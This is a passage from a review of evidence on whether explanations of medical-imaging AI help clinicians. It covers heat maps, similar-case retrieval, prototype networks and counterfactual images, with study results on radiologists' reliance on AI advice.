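The best evidence for heat maps comes from Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. They randomly assigned 113 US radiologists to two groups, which both looked for lung lesions on the same 50 chest radiographs, seven of which had a lesion. Both groups saw an AI score from 0 to 100 for each image, and a score below 90 indicated a suspected lesion. One group also saw a heat map.

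Senoner and colleagues ran a parallel experiment in a Siemens factory, where 48 workers inspected 200 images of circuit boards for defects. The table gives the results of both experiments. Balanced accuracy is the average of how often people were right about images with a lesion or defect and how often they were right about images without one.

| | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heat map | Factory workers, score only | Factory workers, score and heat map |
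|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Lesions or defects found | 90.4% | 90.4% | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Correct advice followed | 72.4% | 82.1% | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Wrong advice overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% | 86.4% | 96.9% |

Radiologists with heat maps were more accurate by 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3) and took no longer per image. Senoner and colleagues had predicted that the maps would help people both to follow correct advice and to overrule wrong advice. In the factory, the maps helped with both. Radiologists with heat maps followed more of the correct advice but overruled less of the wrong advice.

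The AI's published error rates imply that it was wrong on only five of the 50 images, so the drop in overruling could be chance. Still, these results don't suggest that the maps helped radiologists catch the AI's errors. The maps mostly made radiologists agree with the AI more, and the gap between how often they followed right and wrong advice grew only from 30 percentage points to 33.

Agreeing more often helped here because the AI was right nine times out of ten. The average radiologist with a heat map accepted about four more correct answers over the 50 images. Every three radiologists with heat maps also accepted, between them, one extra wrong answer. If the follow rates stayed the same, heat maps would increase the number of appropriate decisions with any AI that is right more than about 42% of the time.

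The heat maps helped only by reducing false alarms. Both groups found the same share of lesions, so the difference in balanced accuracy must come from the 43 healthy images. That difference implies that radiologists with only the score reported a lesion on about 32% of these images, and those with heat maps on about 23%. The AI alone would have raised a false alarm on just 7%, but it missed two of the seven lesions, while the average radiologist missed fewer than one. Fewer false alarms mean fewer unnecessary CT scans, but the maps would not have helped a hospital that worries mainly about missed cancers.

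These numbers are the most useful baseline available for a screening task. To beat a heat map, another format would need to get radiologists to overrule more than about half of the AI's wrong advice while still following roughly 82% of its correct advice.

### The head CT trial

A 2026 trial in *The Lancet Digital Health* seems at first to give stronger support for marking the image. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), an earlier account of the trial, reports that 125 participants from ten countries checked 50 head CT cases for bleeding inside the skull. Each participant read every case in three separate sessions: once without AI, once with the AI's answer alone, and once with the answer and annotations on the scan. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that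 50 participants were radiologists and 75 were novices, meaning other physicians and trainees, and that the AI's advice was right in 80% of cases.

Yesil gives an odds ratio of 1.84 for diagnostic accuracy with annotated advice (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). An improvement of that size would, for example, raise accuracy from 80% unaided to 88%. The ratio compares correct annotated advice with no AI at all, so it excludes cases in which the advice was wrong. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the annotations, because correct advice is likely to improve accuracy with or without them.

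Comparing annotated advice with plain advice would isolate the effect of the annotations. For this comparison, Yesil reports that participants, especially novices, rated annotated advice as slightly more useful (a coefficient of 0.12, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.20). Gaube and colleagues state in their abstract that annotated advice reduced under-reliance and improved performance, mainly on the harder cases with a bleed, but they give no figures there and don't specify whether the improvement was over plain advice or over no AI. The odds ratio of 1.84 therefore can't be compared with the 4.7 points that heat maps added for the chest radiologists.

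The trial's other main finding is that rejecting correct advice harmed diagnostic performance more than accepting wrong advice. This is partly because 40 pieces of advice were correct and only 10 were wrong, so a participant who rejected 10% of the correct advice and accepted 40% of the wrong advice would make four mistakes of each kind. But rejecting correct advice was also associated with high uncertainty, which suggests that participants were discarding the AI's help on the cases where they most needed it.

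Other large experiments also found that clinicians made too little use of AI. *Calibrating Reliance* reports on more than 300 medical professionals who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, in tasks ranging from knee MRI to endoscopy. The advice raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points, and ignoring good advice was the more common and more harmful problem. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, although the two overlap.

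Heat maps may have helped the chest radiologists simply by countering this kind of under-reliance. In the mammography experiment, more than a quarter of the suggestions were wrong and the radiologists' scores tended to follow them, so more agreement with them would have been much riskier.

### Searching, judging and the quality of the marking

The factory results suggest why heat maps help in some experiments and not in others. A circuit board with a missing component is hard to spot among dozens of good ones. With a heat map, a worker can check the marked place instead of searching the whole board, and can usually see at once whether the component is there.

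Grading a brain tumour is a different sort of task, because the neurosurgeons could find the tumour without help but needed to judge what kind it was. Highlighting the tumour doesn't show what kind it is, just as highlighting the lower right lung doesn't show whether the patient has pneumonia or a collapsed lung. Scoring a mammogram also involves judging how suspicious a finding looks.

Looking for lung lesions falls in between. The map can direct the radiologist to a spot, but they still have to decide whether it is a lesion or something else, such as a vessel seen end-on. Gandomkar and colleagues found that radiologists seldom all agreed on what a highlighted area showed. This could be why the chest radiologists, unlike the factory workers, didn't get better at catching the AI's errors. The radiologist also has no highlighted spot to check when the AI has missed the lesion altogether.

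The distinction fits most of the results, but it is an inference from experiments that also differed in their AI, participants and design. The prostate studies fit it less well, because looking for lesions on an MRI scan is a search task and the maps still didn't help, probably because they were inaccurate. In a second study by Gulum and colleagues, ten radiologists rated every type of map poorly, mainly because the maps marked the wrong places, and trusted the AI less as a result.

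In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2024), heat maps affected radiographers' trust in the AI much more than their decisions. The 12 participants, all qualified to write diagnostic reports, viewed X-rays of arms and hands. On abnormal examinations, they disagreed with the location on the heat map 45.8% of the time, but they agreed with the AI's diagnosis on 26 of 30 examinations. They trusted the AI more when the map better matched their own view, but only two said that the AI's feedback would change their diagnosis.

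*Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues, 2025) describes a network designed to mark diseased muscle more precisely on MRI by combining a view of the whole image with one of local detail. Seven radiologists evaluated the maps and still found them lacking in anatomical precision and clinical usefulness.

A map probably has to be accurate to help with a search, but the hand-drawn maps in the mammography experiment suggest that accuracy doesn't protect clinicians from wrong advice. If an AI mistakes a harmless shadow for a tumour, an accurate map highlights the shadow, and a radiologist who also finds it suspicious has one more reason to accept the mistake.

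### Who benefits

Less experienced readers seem to benefit more from AI advice that comes with an explanation. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* describes an experiment with 117 internal and emergency medicine physicians and 106 radiologists. Correct advice with an explanation helped the non-radiologists. The radiologists already diagnosed most of the cases correctly, so they had little room to improve. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that explanations also helped less experienced readers more in breast imaging.

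Experience can't explain the whole pattern. Heat maps helped Senoner and colleagues' radiologists, who had been in the job for 13.5 years on average, but not Jin and colleagues' neurosurgeons, who were mostly trainees. The novices' advantage also depends on the advice being right. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions misled inexperienced radiologists the most.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested what happens when the AI is poor. They showed each of 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers three examinations of the arm or hand. Participants gave their own answer, then saw a heat map, then the AI's diagnosis with its confidence. The AI had done well on laboratory images but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations used here.

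The feedback made participants more accurate overall, but not when the AI was wrong. It also did not help the students on examinations that showed an abnormality. Students have the most to learn from a second opinion on these images, but a heat map gives them no way to check whether that opinion is sound.

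## Do similar cases and prototypes help?

Similar past cases and prototypes both give the clinician images of other patients to compare with the new patient's. For the woman on the ward, either could help the clinician judge whether her haze looks more like pneumonia or a collapsed lung, which the warm patch on the heat map did not show.

Radiologists already tend to look up earlier cases when a new one is difficult, as *A Semantically-Aware Relevance Measure for Content-Based Medical Image Retrieval Evaluation* (2025) describes. But most archives let them search only by patient or by keywords such as the organ or symptom, and some images are hard to sum up in a few keywords. Content-based image retrieval lets them search with the image itself.

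### How a program finds similar cases

To compare two radiographs, a retrieval program passes each one through a neural network and keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers that the network computes on the way to its answer. If the training has gone well, images with similar content have similar vectors. Comparing the radiographs pixel by pixel works badly, because moving the same chest a centimetre to the left would change almost every pixel.

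The program computes the vectors of all the labelled cases in its archive in advance. When a new image arrives, it computes that vector too and shows the past cases whose vectors are closest. One common measure of closeness, which Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024), in *Never tell me the odds*, used for X-rays of the spine, is cosine similarity. It compares the directions of two vectors $a$ and $b$:

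$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

If the new image had the vector (4, 1), a past case with the vector (8, 2) would score 1, the maximum, because it points in the same direction. A case with the vector (1, 4) would score 8/17, or about 0.47. Real vectors have many more numbers, often hundreds.

The AI usually makes its prediction without using the retrieved cases. A classifier that gives the woman's radiograph a pneumonia score of 0.82 would give it the same score if the archive were empty or every label in it were wrong. Similar cases therefore don't explain how the classifier reached its score, but they give the doctor further evidence about the patient, which may be more useful than an explanation.

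### How a prototype network reaches its answer

In a prototype network, the comparison with examples is part of the prediction. The best-known design is ProtoPNet, short for prototypical part network. During training it learns a set of prototypes, each of which is the vector of a small patch from a training image. Given a new image, it computes a vector $z$ for every patch and measures the squared distance from each of these to each prototype $p_j$. It then turns the closest match into a similarity score:

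$$s_j = \max_{z}\; \ln\frac{\|z-p_j\|^2+1}{\|z-p_j\|^2+\varepsilon}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number, such as 0.0001, that keeps the score finite when the match is perfect. The score for diagnosis $c$ is a weighted sum of the similarities:

$$\text{score}_c = \sum_j w_{cj}\, s_j$$

Suppose a network had one prototype for pneumonia and one for a collapsed lung, each with a weight of 1 for its own diagnosis and 0 for the other. In the woman's radiograph, the closest patch to the pneumonia prototype is at a squared distance of 0.1, and the closest to the collapse prototype is at 1. The similarities, which here equal the scores for the two diagnoses, are about 2.40 and 0.69. The usual conversion of scores into probabilities gives pneumonia 85% and a collapsed lung 15%.

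The doctor would see the patch of the patient's lung, the training patch it matched, and the score. The prediction depends only on these matches and scores, so showing every prototype would explain it fully, but real networks have too many to show. Nicolson and colleagues started with 65 prototypes, and the four they could show for an image accounted for only 42% of the model's reasoning on average. They removed the prototypes' smaller weights and retrained the model, which raised the share to 80%.

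The display also doesn't show why the network matched two patches. The doctor sees haze in both and assumes the haze is the reason, but the network may have matched them on overall brightness or a monitoring lead.

### A typical image against a box

An experiment published in *Radiology* in 2024 compared a typical image with a bounding box as explanations for 220 US physicians. Of these, 132 were radiologists and the others worked in internal or emergency medicine. Three-quarters were residents (specialists in training).

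Each physician read eight chest radiographs with short clinical histories. They opened each radiograph before seeing advice from what they believed was an AI, with a confidence level between 65% and 94%. The advice was right on six radiographs and wrong on two, in random order. The physicians could accept, modify or reject it.

The experimenters randomly assigned physicians to two groups. One group saw boxes around the regions that had supposedly led to the AI's diagnosis. The other saw the patient's radiograph beside a typical example of that diagnosis, with a note that the AI had found the two similar. Three expert radiologists made all the explanations by hand, so the experiment compared the formats without the faults that software might introduce.

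When the advice was right, physicians made the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with prototypes. When the advice was wrong, the rates were 23.6% with boxes and 26.1% with prototypes. Only the first difference was statistically significant.

Every radiograph came with correct advice for some physicians and wrong advice for others, so hard images can't explain why accuracy fell so far under wrong advice. One radiograph showed a collarbone dislocated from the breastbone. All 75 physicians who saw the correct diagnosis with a box got it right. When the AI instead reported a pleural plaque, a patch of thickening on the lining of the lung, only 3 of the 23 physicians who saw a box got the diagnosis right.

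Even if the small advantage of prototypes when the AI is wrong is real, it matters very little. If $p$ is the share of cases the AI gets right, overall accuracy (in percent) is $92.8p + 23.6(1-p)$ with boxes and $85.3p + 26.1(1-p)$ with prototypes. Prototypes come out ahead only when $7.5p$ is less than $2.5(1-p)$, which requires an AI that is right less than a quarter of the time, and no hospital would buy one that poor. With the experiment's mix of three right answers to one wrong, accuracy is 75.5% with boxes and 70.5% with prototypes.

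When the advice was correct, about half of the boxes' advantage over prototypes came from two radiographs. Physicians recognised a rib fracture 64% of the time with a box and 46% with a prototype, and a hiatus hernia (part of the stomach pushed up into the chest) 97% of the time with a box and 80% with a prototype. The overall gap was 7.5 percentage points, but it was 3.7 points on the other six radiographs. On one of those six, which showed pneumonia, the prototype group did slightly better than the box group, at 96% against 94%.

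This fits the idea that marking a region helps with searching. A box can show which of the patient's ribs is broken, which a typical radiograph of a broken rib can't do. Pneumonia is often easier to find than to identify, so comparison may help more there, but a two-point difference isn't evidence that it does.

### What "simple trust" measures

The experimenters also calculated what they called simple trust, the physician's percentage agreement with the AI's advice divided by the seconds spent considering it. A large positive value means quick agreement, a large negative value means quick disagreement, and a value near zero means the physician took longer either way.

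Simple trust was higher with boxes than with prototypes, both when the advice was right and when it was wrong. The experimenters interpreted simple trust as reliance without verification and warned that boxes might make over-reliance worse. But a physician may also agree quickly because the advice is easy to check, as with a box around a broken rib. The accuracy figures don't settle the question, because each physician saw only two pieces of wrong advice and the study could have missed a modest difference.

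The physicians gave no sign of noticing this. Their ratings of the advice's usefulness and their confidence in their diagnoses did not differ significantly between the two formats.

Boxes did better than prototypes when the AI was right, but the experiment had no group that saw the advice without an explanation, so it can't show whether either format was better than no explanation. Prototypes might have helped a little and boxes more, or prototypes might have done harm.

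### Four examples of the AI's diagnosis

Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, compared example images with heat maps. They recruited 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, to read 12 chest radiographs each and choose among 14 diagnoses. Each physician read three radiographs without AI, three with the AI's diagnosis alone, three with the diagnosis and an optional heat map, and three with the diagnosis and four example images.

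The examples were radiographs in which other physicians had confirmed the diagnosis the AI proposed. The program chose them by label rather than by resemblance to the patient's image. Solomon and colleagues call the method two-factor retrieval because, before accepting the AI's answer, the physician can check both that the examples show the disease and that the patient's image matches them.

The AI was right on two-thirds of the images. The last column of the table combines the first two in that proportion.

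| Format | Correct diagnosis when AI right | Correct diagnosis when AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% | 38% |
| AI's diagnosis | 64% | 27% | 52% |
| Diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% | 52% |
| Diagnosis and four examples | 69% | 27% | 55% |

Accuracy with the examples was 70% on images the AI got right, though Solomon and colleagues report this figure as overall accuracy. On those images, accuracy was 5 percentage points higher with the examples than with the diagnosis alone. Each average has a 95% confidence interval of about 12 points either way, so the difference is weak evidence of a benefit. The examples did not improve accuracy when the AI was wrong.

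The physicians did no worse with wrong advice than they did on the same kinds of image without AI. Solomon and colleagues suggest that the physicians ignored the AI when it was wrong and relied on their own expertise. The figures can't establish that, because a physician who replaced their own mistake with the AI's would count as wrong both times. This could have happened often, since there were 14 diagnoses to choose from and three-quarters of the unaided answers were wrong.

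Examples look more promising in some subgroups. Radiologists given correct advice scored about 65% with examples, 60% with the diagnosis alone and 50% with a heat map. When physicians had little confidence in their answers, they were right about 30% of the time with examples, 15% with the diagnosis alone and 10% with a heat map. These differences are large, but the 25 radiologists each read only three radiographs per format, which gave about 50 answers per format when the advice was correct.

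### A prototype network in the hands of sonographers

In both experiments, the examples appeared beside the AI's answer but played no part in producing it. Nicolson and colleagues, by contrast, tested a real prototype network, ProtoPNet. Ten clinicians (nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar) estimated fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. ProtoPNet chooses among categories, so the researchers divided the range from 13 to 42 weeks into 13 intervals, most about two weeks long. The explanation, described in the instructions as "this looks like that", used heat maps and boxes to pair parts of the new image with parts of training images of known age.

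The participants worked through 65 images in each of three stages, at least a day apart. They estimated the age first without the model, then with the model's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and the explanation.

| | Alone | With the model's estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Estimates within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
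| Appropriate reliance | not applicable | 65.8% | 69.2% |

The model's estimate clearly helped. None of the further changes in the last column was statistically significant, and some of the improvement may have come from practice, since the explanations always came last. The weight of advice rose from 0.65 to 0.71, but this change wasn't statistically significant either.

The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the participants would have done better by copying it. With the explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance. This is less surprising given that sonographers normally work out a fetus's age by measuring its head, and nobody is trained to judge it from the picture, as the participants had to do here.

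Individual results varied widely around the averages. Six participants became more accurate with explanations, by up to 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. One of the two who improved most stayed within the model's range on 49% of images without explanations and 98% with them. This participant wrote that seeing the area the model was looking at had improved "my level of trust and understanding". Another participant's agreement with the model fell from 97% to 69%, and their error grew by 4.4 days. This participant said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought".

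In these two cases, the explanation seems to have worked mainly by changing how much the person deferred to a model that was better than they were. But the other participant who improved by 7.1 days agreed with the model only slightly more often than before, 37% of the time instead of 29%.

In several comments, participants described comparisons that made no sense to them. One couldn't understand why some explanations related to ages completely different from that of the image on the screen. Another complained that the boxes sometimes marked the back of the skull and sometimes the forehead, while the new image showed the head in another position. That participant's accuracy barely changed. A prototype network does use these matches, so the explanations may have been faithful to the model but still unhelpful.

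Unfamiliarity may have been part of the trouble, as none of the participants had used heat maps to analyse images before. Over the course of the study, their agreement that they would be comfortable using such software in their own practice fell from 4.3 to 3.5 on a five-point scale.

### Similar cases in place of a verdict

Cabitza and colleagues removed the AI's answer. They asked 16 orthopaedists (ten spine specialists and six residents) to decide whether each of 18 spine X-rays showed a fracture. After each initial answer, the program showed three similar past cases with their true diagnoses. Two diagnoses matched the orthopaedist's answer and one was the opposite. The orthopaedist then gave a final answer.

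Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. The original paper reports that this improvement was not significant (p = 0.53), although Ud Din and colleagues call it significant in their review. The orthopaedists changed only 16 of their 288 decisions, correcting 11 mistakes (18% of their initial mistakes) and abandoning 5 correct answers (2% of their initial correct answers). Cabitza and colleagues estimate that it would take about 6,000 decisions to confirm an effect on accuracy of this size.

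The residents were more accurate than the specialists before seeing the similar cases (83% against 76%), perhaps because they tried harder. They spent about 15% longer on the task. Six of the ten specialists became more accurate with the cases, but none of the residents did, even though the residents rated the cases as more useful than the specialists did. When an orthopaedist's confidence changed, it rose about twice as often as it fell.

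The layout may have contributed to that, because two of the three cases always matched the orthopaedist's first answer, whether or not it was correct. An orthopaedist who had missed a fracture would therefore see two healthy spines and one broken one.

This study is also one of only two that Ud Din and colleagues count as evidence that explanations make clinicians less likely to accept wrong AI predictions. However, the program made no predictions. A display without predictions can't lead clinicians to follow a wrong one, which is an advantage, but the experiment doesn't show that similar cases help clinicians reject wrong predictions.

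### Pathologists and laypeople

*Accurate and Scalable Multimodal Pathology Retrieval via Attentive Vision-Language Alignment* (2025) reports much larger gains from a more recent retrieval experiment. The paper presents PathSearch, a program that finds similar microscope slides. Four pathologists graded slides of hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common liver cancer, before and after seeing the five slides that PathSearch ranked as most similar. Their average accuracy rose from 51% to 81%.

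| Pathologist | Without similar slides | With similar slides |
|---|---|---|
| Early-career, first | 44% | 72% |
| Early-career, second | 48% | 92% |
| Mid-career | 56% | 72% |
| Senior | 56% | 88% |

All four improved by at least 16 percentage points, which is unlikely to be luck. Tumour grade also suits comparison, because it is a position on a scale and slides of known grade show what each step looks like. But fetal age is on a scale too, and comparison helped little there. One difference is that the pathologists compared whole slides, while the sonographers had to interpret matched fragments.

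Four pathologists is a very small sample, and the effects varied by pathologist and task. Some of the improvement may also have come from looking at the cases a second time. The study reports the change in accuracy but not how often a pathologist abandoned a correct grade, so it provides little evidence about mistakes caused by the retrieved slides. Confidence rose for every pathologist on both tasks, so higher confidence did not indicate which answers had improved.

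Much of the remaining support for examples comes from experiments with laypeople. In a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, described by Kenny and colleagues, non-experts made predictions from census data and classified short biographies. Some saw the AI's advice with a saliency explanation, which highlighted the most influential entries or words, while others saw it with similar examples. Only the examples improved overall performance on either task. On the census task, people shown the saliency explanation did worse than people with no AI.

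The comparison of the two explanations is fair because both groups had AI advice, but it used tables and text. Seeing where two radiographs differ takes years of training, while a layperson can compare two census records. The 118 non-experts in the review by Ud Din and colleagues did look at radiographs, but the examples that beat heat maps were altered versions of the same image, not images of other patients.

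### Do comparisons make clinicians think harder?

Ud Din and colleagues attribute the good results of example-based methods to the effort of using them. They argue that a clinician can glance at a highlighted region but has to compare an example with the patient's image and weigh the alternatives, and that this deliberation counteracts automation bias. If they are right, clinicians who see examples should take longer and overrule wrong advice more often.

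The physicians in the *Radiology* experiment spent longer on advice with a prototype than on advice with a box (about 23 seconds against 19), but they did not reach significantly more correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong. In Solomon and colleagues' experiment, accuracy under wrong advice was 27% with examples, the same as with the diagnosis alone. The sonographers spent slightly longer per image with the explanations (19.6 seconds against 17.2, a difference that could be chance), and their reliance was not significantly more appropriate.

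A small study points towards harm. Gallée and colleagues, whose work Ud Din and colleagues summarise, showed six radiologists a model that explained its predictions with prototypes and scores for visual features. The explanations increased the radiologists' confidence in both correct and incorrect predictions.

Both experiments on chest radiographs showed examples of only the diagnosis that the AI had proposed, which may explain their results. If the AI wrongly reports pneumonia, the ward doctor sees a typical case of pneumonia beside the patient's radiograph, finds haze in both and has one more reason to agree. To weigh the alternatives, the doctor would also need to compare the radiograph with an example of a collapsed lung.

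Cabitza and colleagues did show cases for both possible answers, and their orthopaedists changed 6% of their answers. They changed them for the better twice as often as for the worse, but so few changes don't show much deliberation. The theory may still be right about displays that set the competing diagnoses side by side, but the evidence is against it for examples of the AI's own answer.

The review's favourable view of example-based methods is also based on an incomplete set of experiments. It does not include the study of 220 physicians or the fetal ultrasound study with ten participants, and both had less encouraging results than the studies it includes.

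### When the nearest case has the wrong diagnosis

A past case can closely resemble the patient's image and still have a different diagnosis. In the orthopaedic study, one X-ray showed a fracture that was hard to see without a CT or MRI scan. The most similar cases were healthy spines, which could have reassured an orthopaedist who was about to miss the fracture. Another spine was healthy, but its closest match had a fracture, which could have prompted an unnecessary scan. Cabitza and colleagues consider the first kind of error much more serious because the patient may go without treatment.

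Such neighbours are most likely when the difference between two diagnoses is subtle, which is when a clinician most wants help. The program did well on other X-rays. For a type of fracture that makes up only about 3% of spinal fractures, it found another example of the same type, although expert readers recognised that fracture easily anyway. The retrieved cases were more valuable for two X-rays with a less obvious break at the front upper corner of a vertebra, where the program found confirmed fractures with the same pattern.

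Computed similarity can also differ from a clinician's judgment. Two radiographs may have nearby vectors because the patients lay in the same position or the same machine took both pictures. Cabitza (2024), in a separate user study of radiological images, argues that computed similarity must agree with human assessments to give reliable and comprehensible support. Cabitza and colleagues therefore chose cosine similarity, which had agreed best with people's ratings in an earlier comparison of measures.

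Doctors need retrieved cases to be medically relevant as well as similar in appearance. Simple tests of retrieval count each returned image as either relevant or irrelevant. *A Semantically-Aware Relevance Measure for Content-Based Medical Image Retrieval Evaluation* instead proposes a graded score based on how closely the medical concepts attached to two images are related. A search that returned a different kind of lung infection would then lose fewer points than one that returned a broken rib. Such a score is useful for choosing a search program, but the errors it penalizes lightly could be the ones that mislead a doctor deciding between two related diseases.

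The mix of cases in the archive also affects which ones the doctor sees. Suppose the archive holds nine radiographs of pneumonia for every one of a collapsed lung, and the woman's image resembles both equally. About nine in ten of her nearest neighbours will show pneumonia. That is informative if patients like her have the two conditions in the same proportion, but it would mislead the doctor on a surgical ward, where collapse is common. Showing a fixed number of cases for each diagnosis avoids this problem but hides how common each diagnosis is.

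### Other patients' images

Similar cases and prototypes raise a privacy concern because they show other patients' images, whereas a heat map needs only the image of the patient being treated. Even with names removed, text within the image, an unusual implant or a rare disease could identify someone, especially to staff at the same hospital. Rare diseases are particularly difficult because an example is most useful when few clinicians have seen the disease, which is also when the patient is easiest to recognise.

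The risk depends on where the examples come from. A hospital that searches its own archive can keep the images inside its existing systems and limit who sees them. A company that sells a prototype network has to supply pieces of its training images with the software, because the explanation displays them. If a patient later withdraws permission, the company can't just delete the picture, because the network uses the prototype to make predictions. The company would have to replace the prototype and retest the network.

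Both experiments on chest radiographs used images from public research collections, so the researchers could show them to physicians anywhere. A hospital could also use public images and avoid most of the privacy problem, but its doctors would then compare their patients with people from another hospital, where the machines, diseases and labelling habits may differ.

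## Does showing what would change the AI's answer help?

Another patient's radiograph reflects differences in age, build and position as well as disease, so the doctor has to work out which differences matter. *MiMICRI*, which describes a tool for explaining heart-image classifiers, reports that participants in an earlier study raised this problem. A counterfactual image avoids it by changing the finding in the same patient's image. The ward doctor would see the woman's own radiograph beside a copy altered just enough that the AI no longer answers "pneumonia".

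### The smallest realistic change

A program that makes counterfactuals solves an optimisation problem. In the version described in *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a survey, it looks for an image that stays close to the original while the model's prediction comes close to a chosen target. Call the original image $x$, the altered one $x'$, the AI's score $f$ and the target score $t$, and let $d$ measure how much two images differ. The program then minimises

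$$d(x,x') + \lambda\,\big(f(x')-t\big)^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets how heavily missing the target counts against changing the image.

Taken literally, this formula gives useless answers. Suppose the target for the woman's radiograph is 0.20. One altered copy clears the haze from her right lung, and another changes thousands of pixels too slightly to see. Both lower the score from 0.82 to 0.20. If $d$ is 3 for the first copy and 0.1 for the second, the formula selects the second, although the doctor would learn nothing from it. Neural networks are vulnerable to such invisible changes, which engineers call adversarial attacks. Counterfactual methods therefore also require the altered image to look realistic, and they differ mainly in how they enforce this.

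If the realistic copy has no haze, the doctor learns that the AI relied on the haze. If the haze stays and a monitoring lead disappears, the AI relied on the lead. But clearing the haze doesn't help to tell pneumonia from a collapsed lung, because a clear lung would count against both. To tell them apart, the doctor needs a copy that the AI would label "collapsed lung". That copy might show a raised diaphragm and crowded ribs, which are signs of lost lung volume, and the doctor could check whether the real radiograph has them.

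### Translating "diseased" into "healthy"

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, can produce realistic images. It has a generator, which makes images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones. Each improves by competing with the other. *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) builds on a variant called CycleGAN, which has two generators. One turns normal chest radiographs into radiographs with pneumonia, and the other does the reverse. An image converted by one generator and then converted back by the other has to end up close to the original, which discourages the generators from moving the ribs or the heart. Training doesn't require pairs of radiographs showing the same patient with and without the disease.

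An ordinary CycleGAN learns the difference between two piles of labelled images, and the classifier plays no part in that. Mertes and colleagues therefore added a term that penalises the generator when the classifier isn't convinced. For a radiograph on its way from pneumonia to normal, the penalty is

$$p_{\text{pneumonia}}^2 + (1-p_{\text{normal}})^2$$

where the two $p$ values are the classifier's probabilities for the translated image. If the classifier still gives pneumonia 30%, the penalty is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. At 5% it is only 0.005.

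With the extra term, the translated image changed the classifier's answer for 94.7% of the 2,972 test radiographs, compared with 37.8% for the ordinary CycleGAN. The method worked less well in the direction the ward doctor needs. It changed the answer for 99.8% of the normal radiographs but only 87.2% of those with a lung opacity.

The classifier also had only two answers, normal and pneumonia, and the researchers had left out radiographs with other abnormalities. To cover more diagnoses, they would need a separate CycleGAN for every pair, which is $k(k-1)/2$ CycleGANs for $k$ diagnoses, or 91 for 14.

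### An animation that fades the finding

*Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (Cohen, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) uses an autoencoder instead of a GAN because GANs are slow and difficult to train. The autoencoder has an encoder network $E$, which compresses an image into a short code $z$, and a decoder network $D$, which rebuilds the image from $z$. The classifier $f$ can be any existing network whose gradients can be computed, and it needs no retraining.

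The program first encodes the radiograph. It then computes how the classifier's score for the rebuilt image would change with each number in the code, moves the code in that direction, and decodes the result:

$$z_\lambda = z + \lambda\,\frac{\partial f(D(z))}{\partial z}, \qquad x'_\lambda = D(z_\lambda)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the size of the step. A positive value exaggerates whatever raised the score, and a negative value removes it. Decoding a series of steps gives the frames of a short looping video, in which the woman's haze might fade and return. The decoder keeps the images realistic because it can only produce things it has learned to rebuild.

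This protection can also remove useful detail. Cohen and colleagues found that a code with too many numbers gave spotty changes unrelated to the disease, while one with too few lost small features such as ribs. They chose 4,608 numbers, but rebuilding a radiograph without any shift still lowered the classifier's score by 0.12 on average when the image had the finding. The woman's 0.82 might therefore fall to about 0.70 before the animation begins, because every frame would be missing some of the evidence the classifier used.

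### What diffusion models changed

Recent work mostly uses diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into an image by removing a little noise at a time. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, applied one to photographs of the retina. Their program adds noise to the patient's photograph but stops halfway so that much of the original remains. As it removes the noise, it uses the classifier's gradient to move the image towards the target diagnosis and a penalty to keep it close to the original. Generating one image takes a little over a minute.

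Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers then tried to pick out the altered photograph from sets of three. They succeeded 36.3% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. When an older method that uses no diffusion model had altered the photographs, the ophthalmologists succeeded about 90% of the time. In a second test, five ophthalmologists graded real photographs for diabetic eye disease with 81% accuracy and altered ones with 78%, so they interpreted the added and removed lesions roughly as intended. The altered photographs in this test were selected from those that most people had already mistaken for real ones. On cross-sectional scans of the retina, the experts spotted the altered images more often than chance.

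Two other designs tie the counterfactual image more closely to the prediction. *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty* (2025) uses the same diffusion model to classify the image and generate the counterfactual. The model tries to reconstruct the image under each diagnosis and picks the diagnosis with the smallest error. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses a database of explanations taken from training images that the classifier had classified as positive.

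These advances concern how good the images are. Whether the images improve a clinician's decisions is a separate question, with much less evidence.

### What 118 laypeople understood

Mertes and colleagues ran the best-known user study. They recruited people through an online work platform and analysed data from 118 of them, only eight of whom reported any experience in health care. They randomly assigned each person to see counterfactual images, LIME heat maps or LRP heat maps as explanations for the pneumonia classifier. LIME highlights patches of the image that were important to the prediction, while LRP traces the score back through the network to individual pixels.

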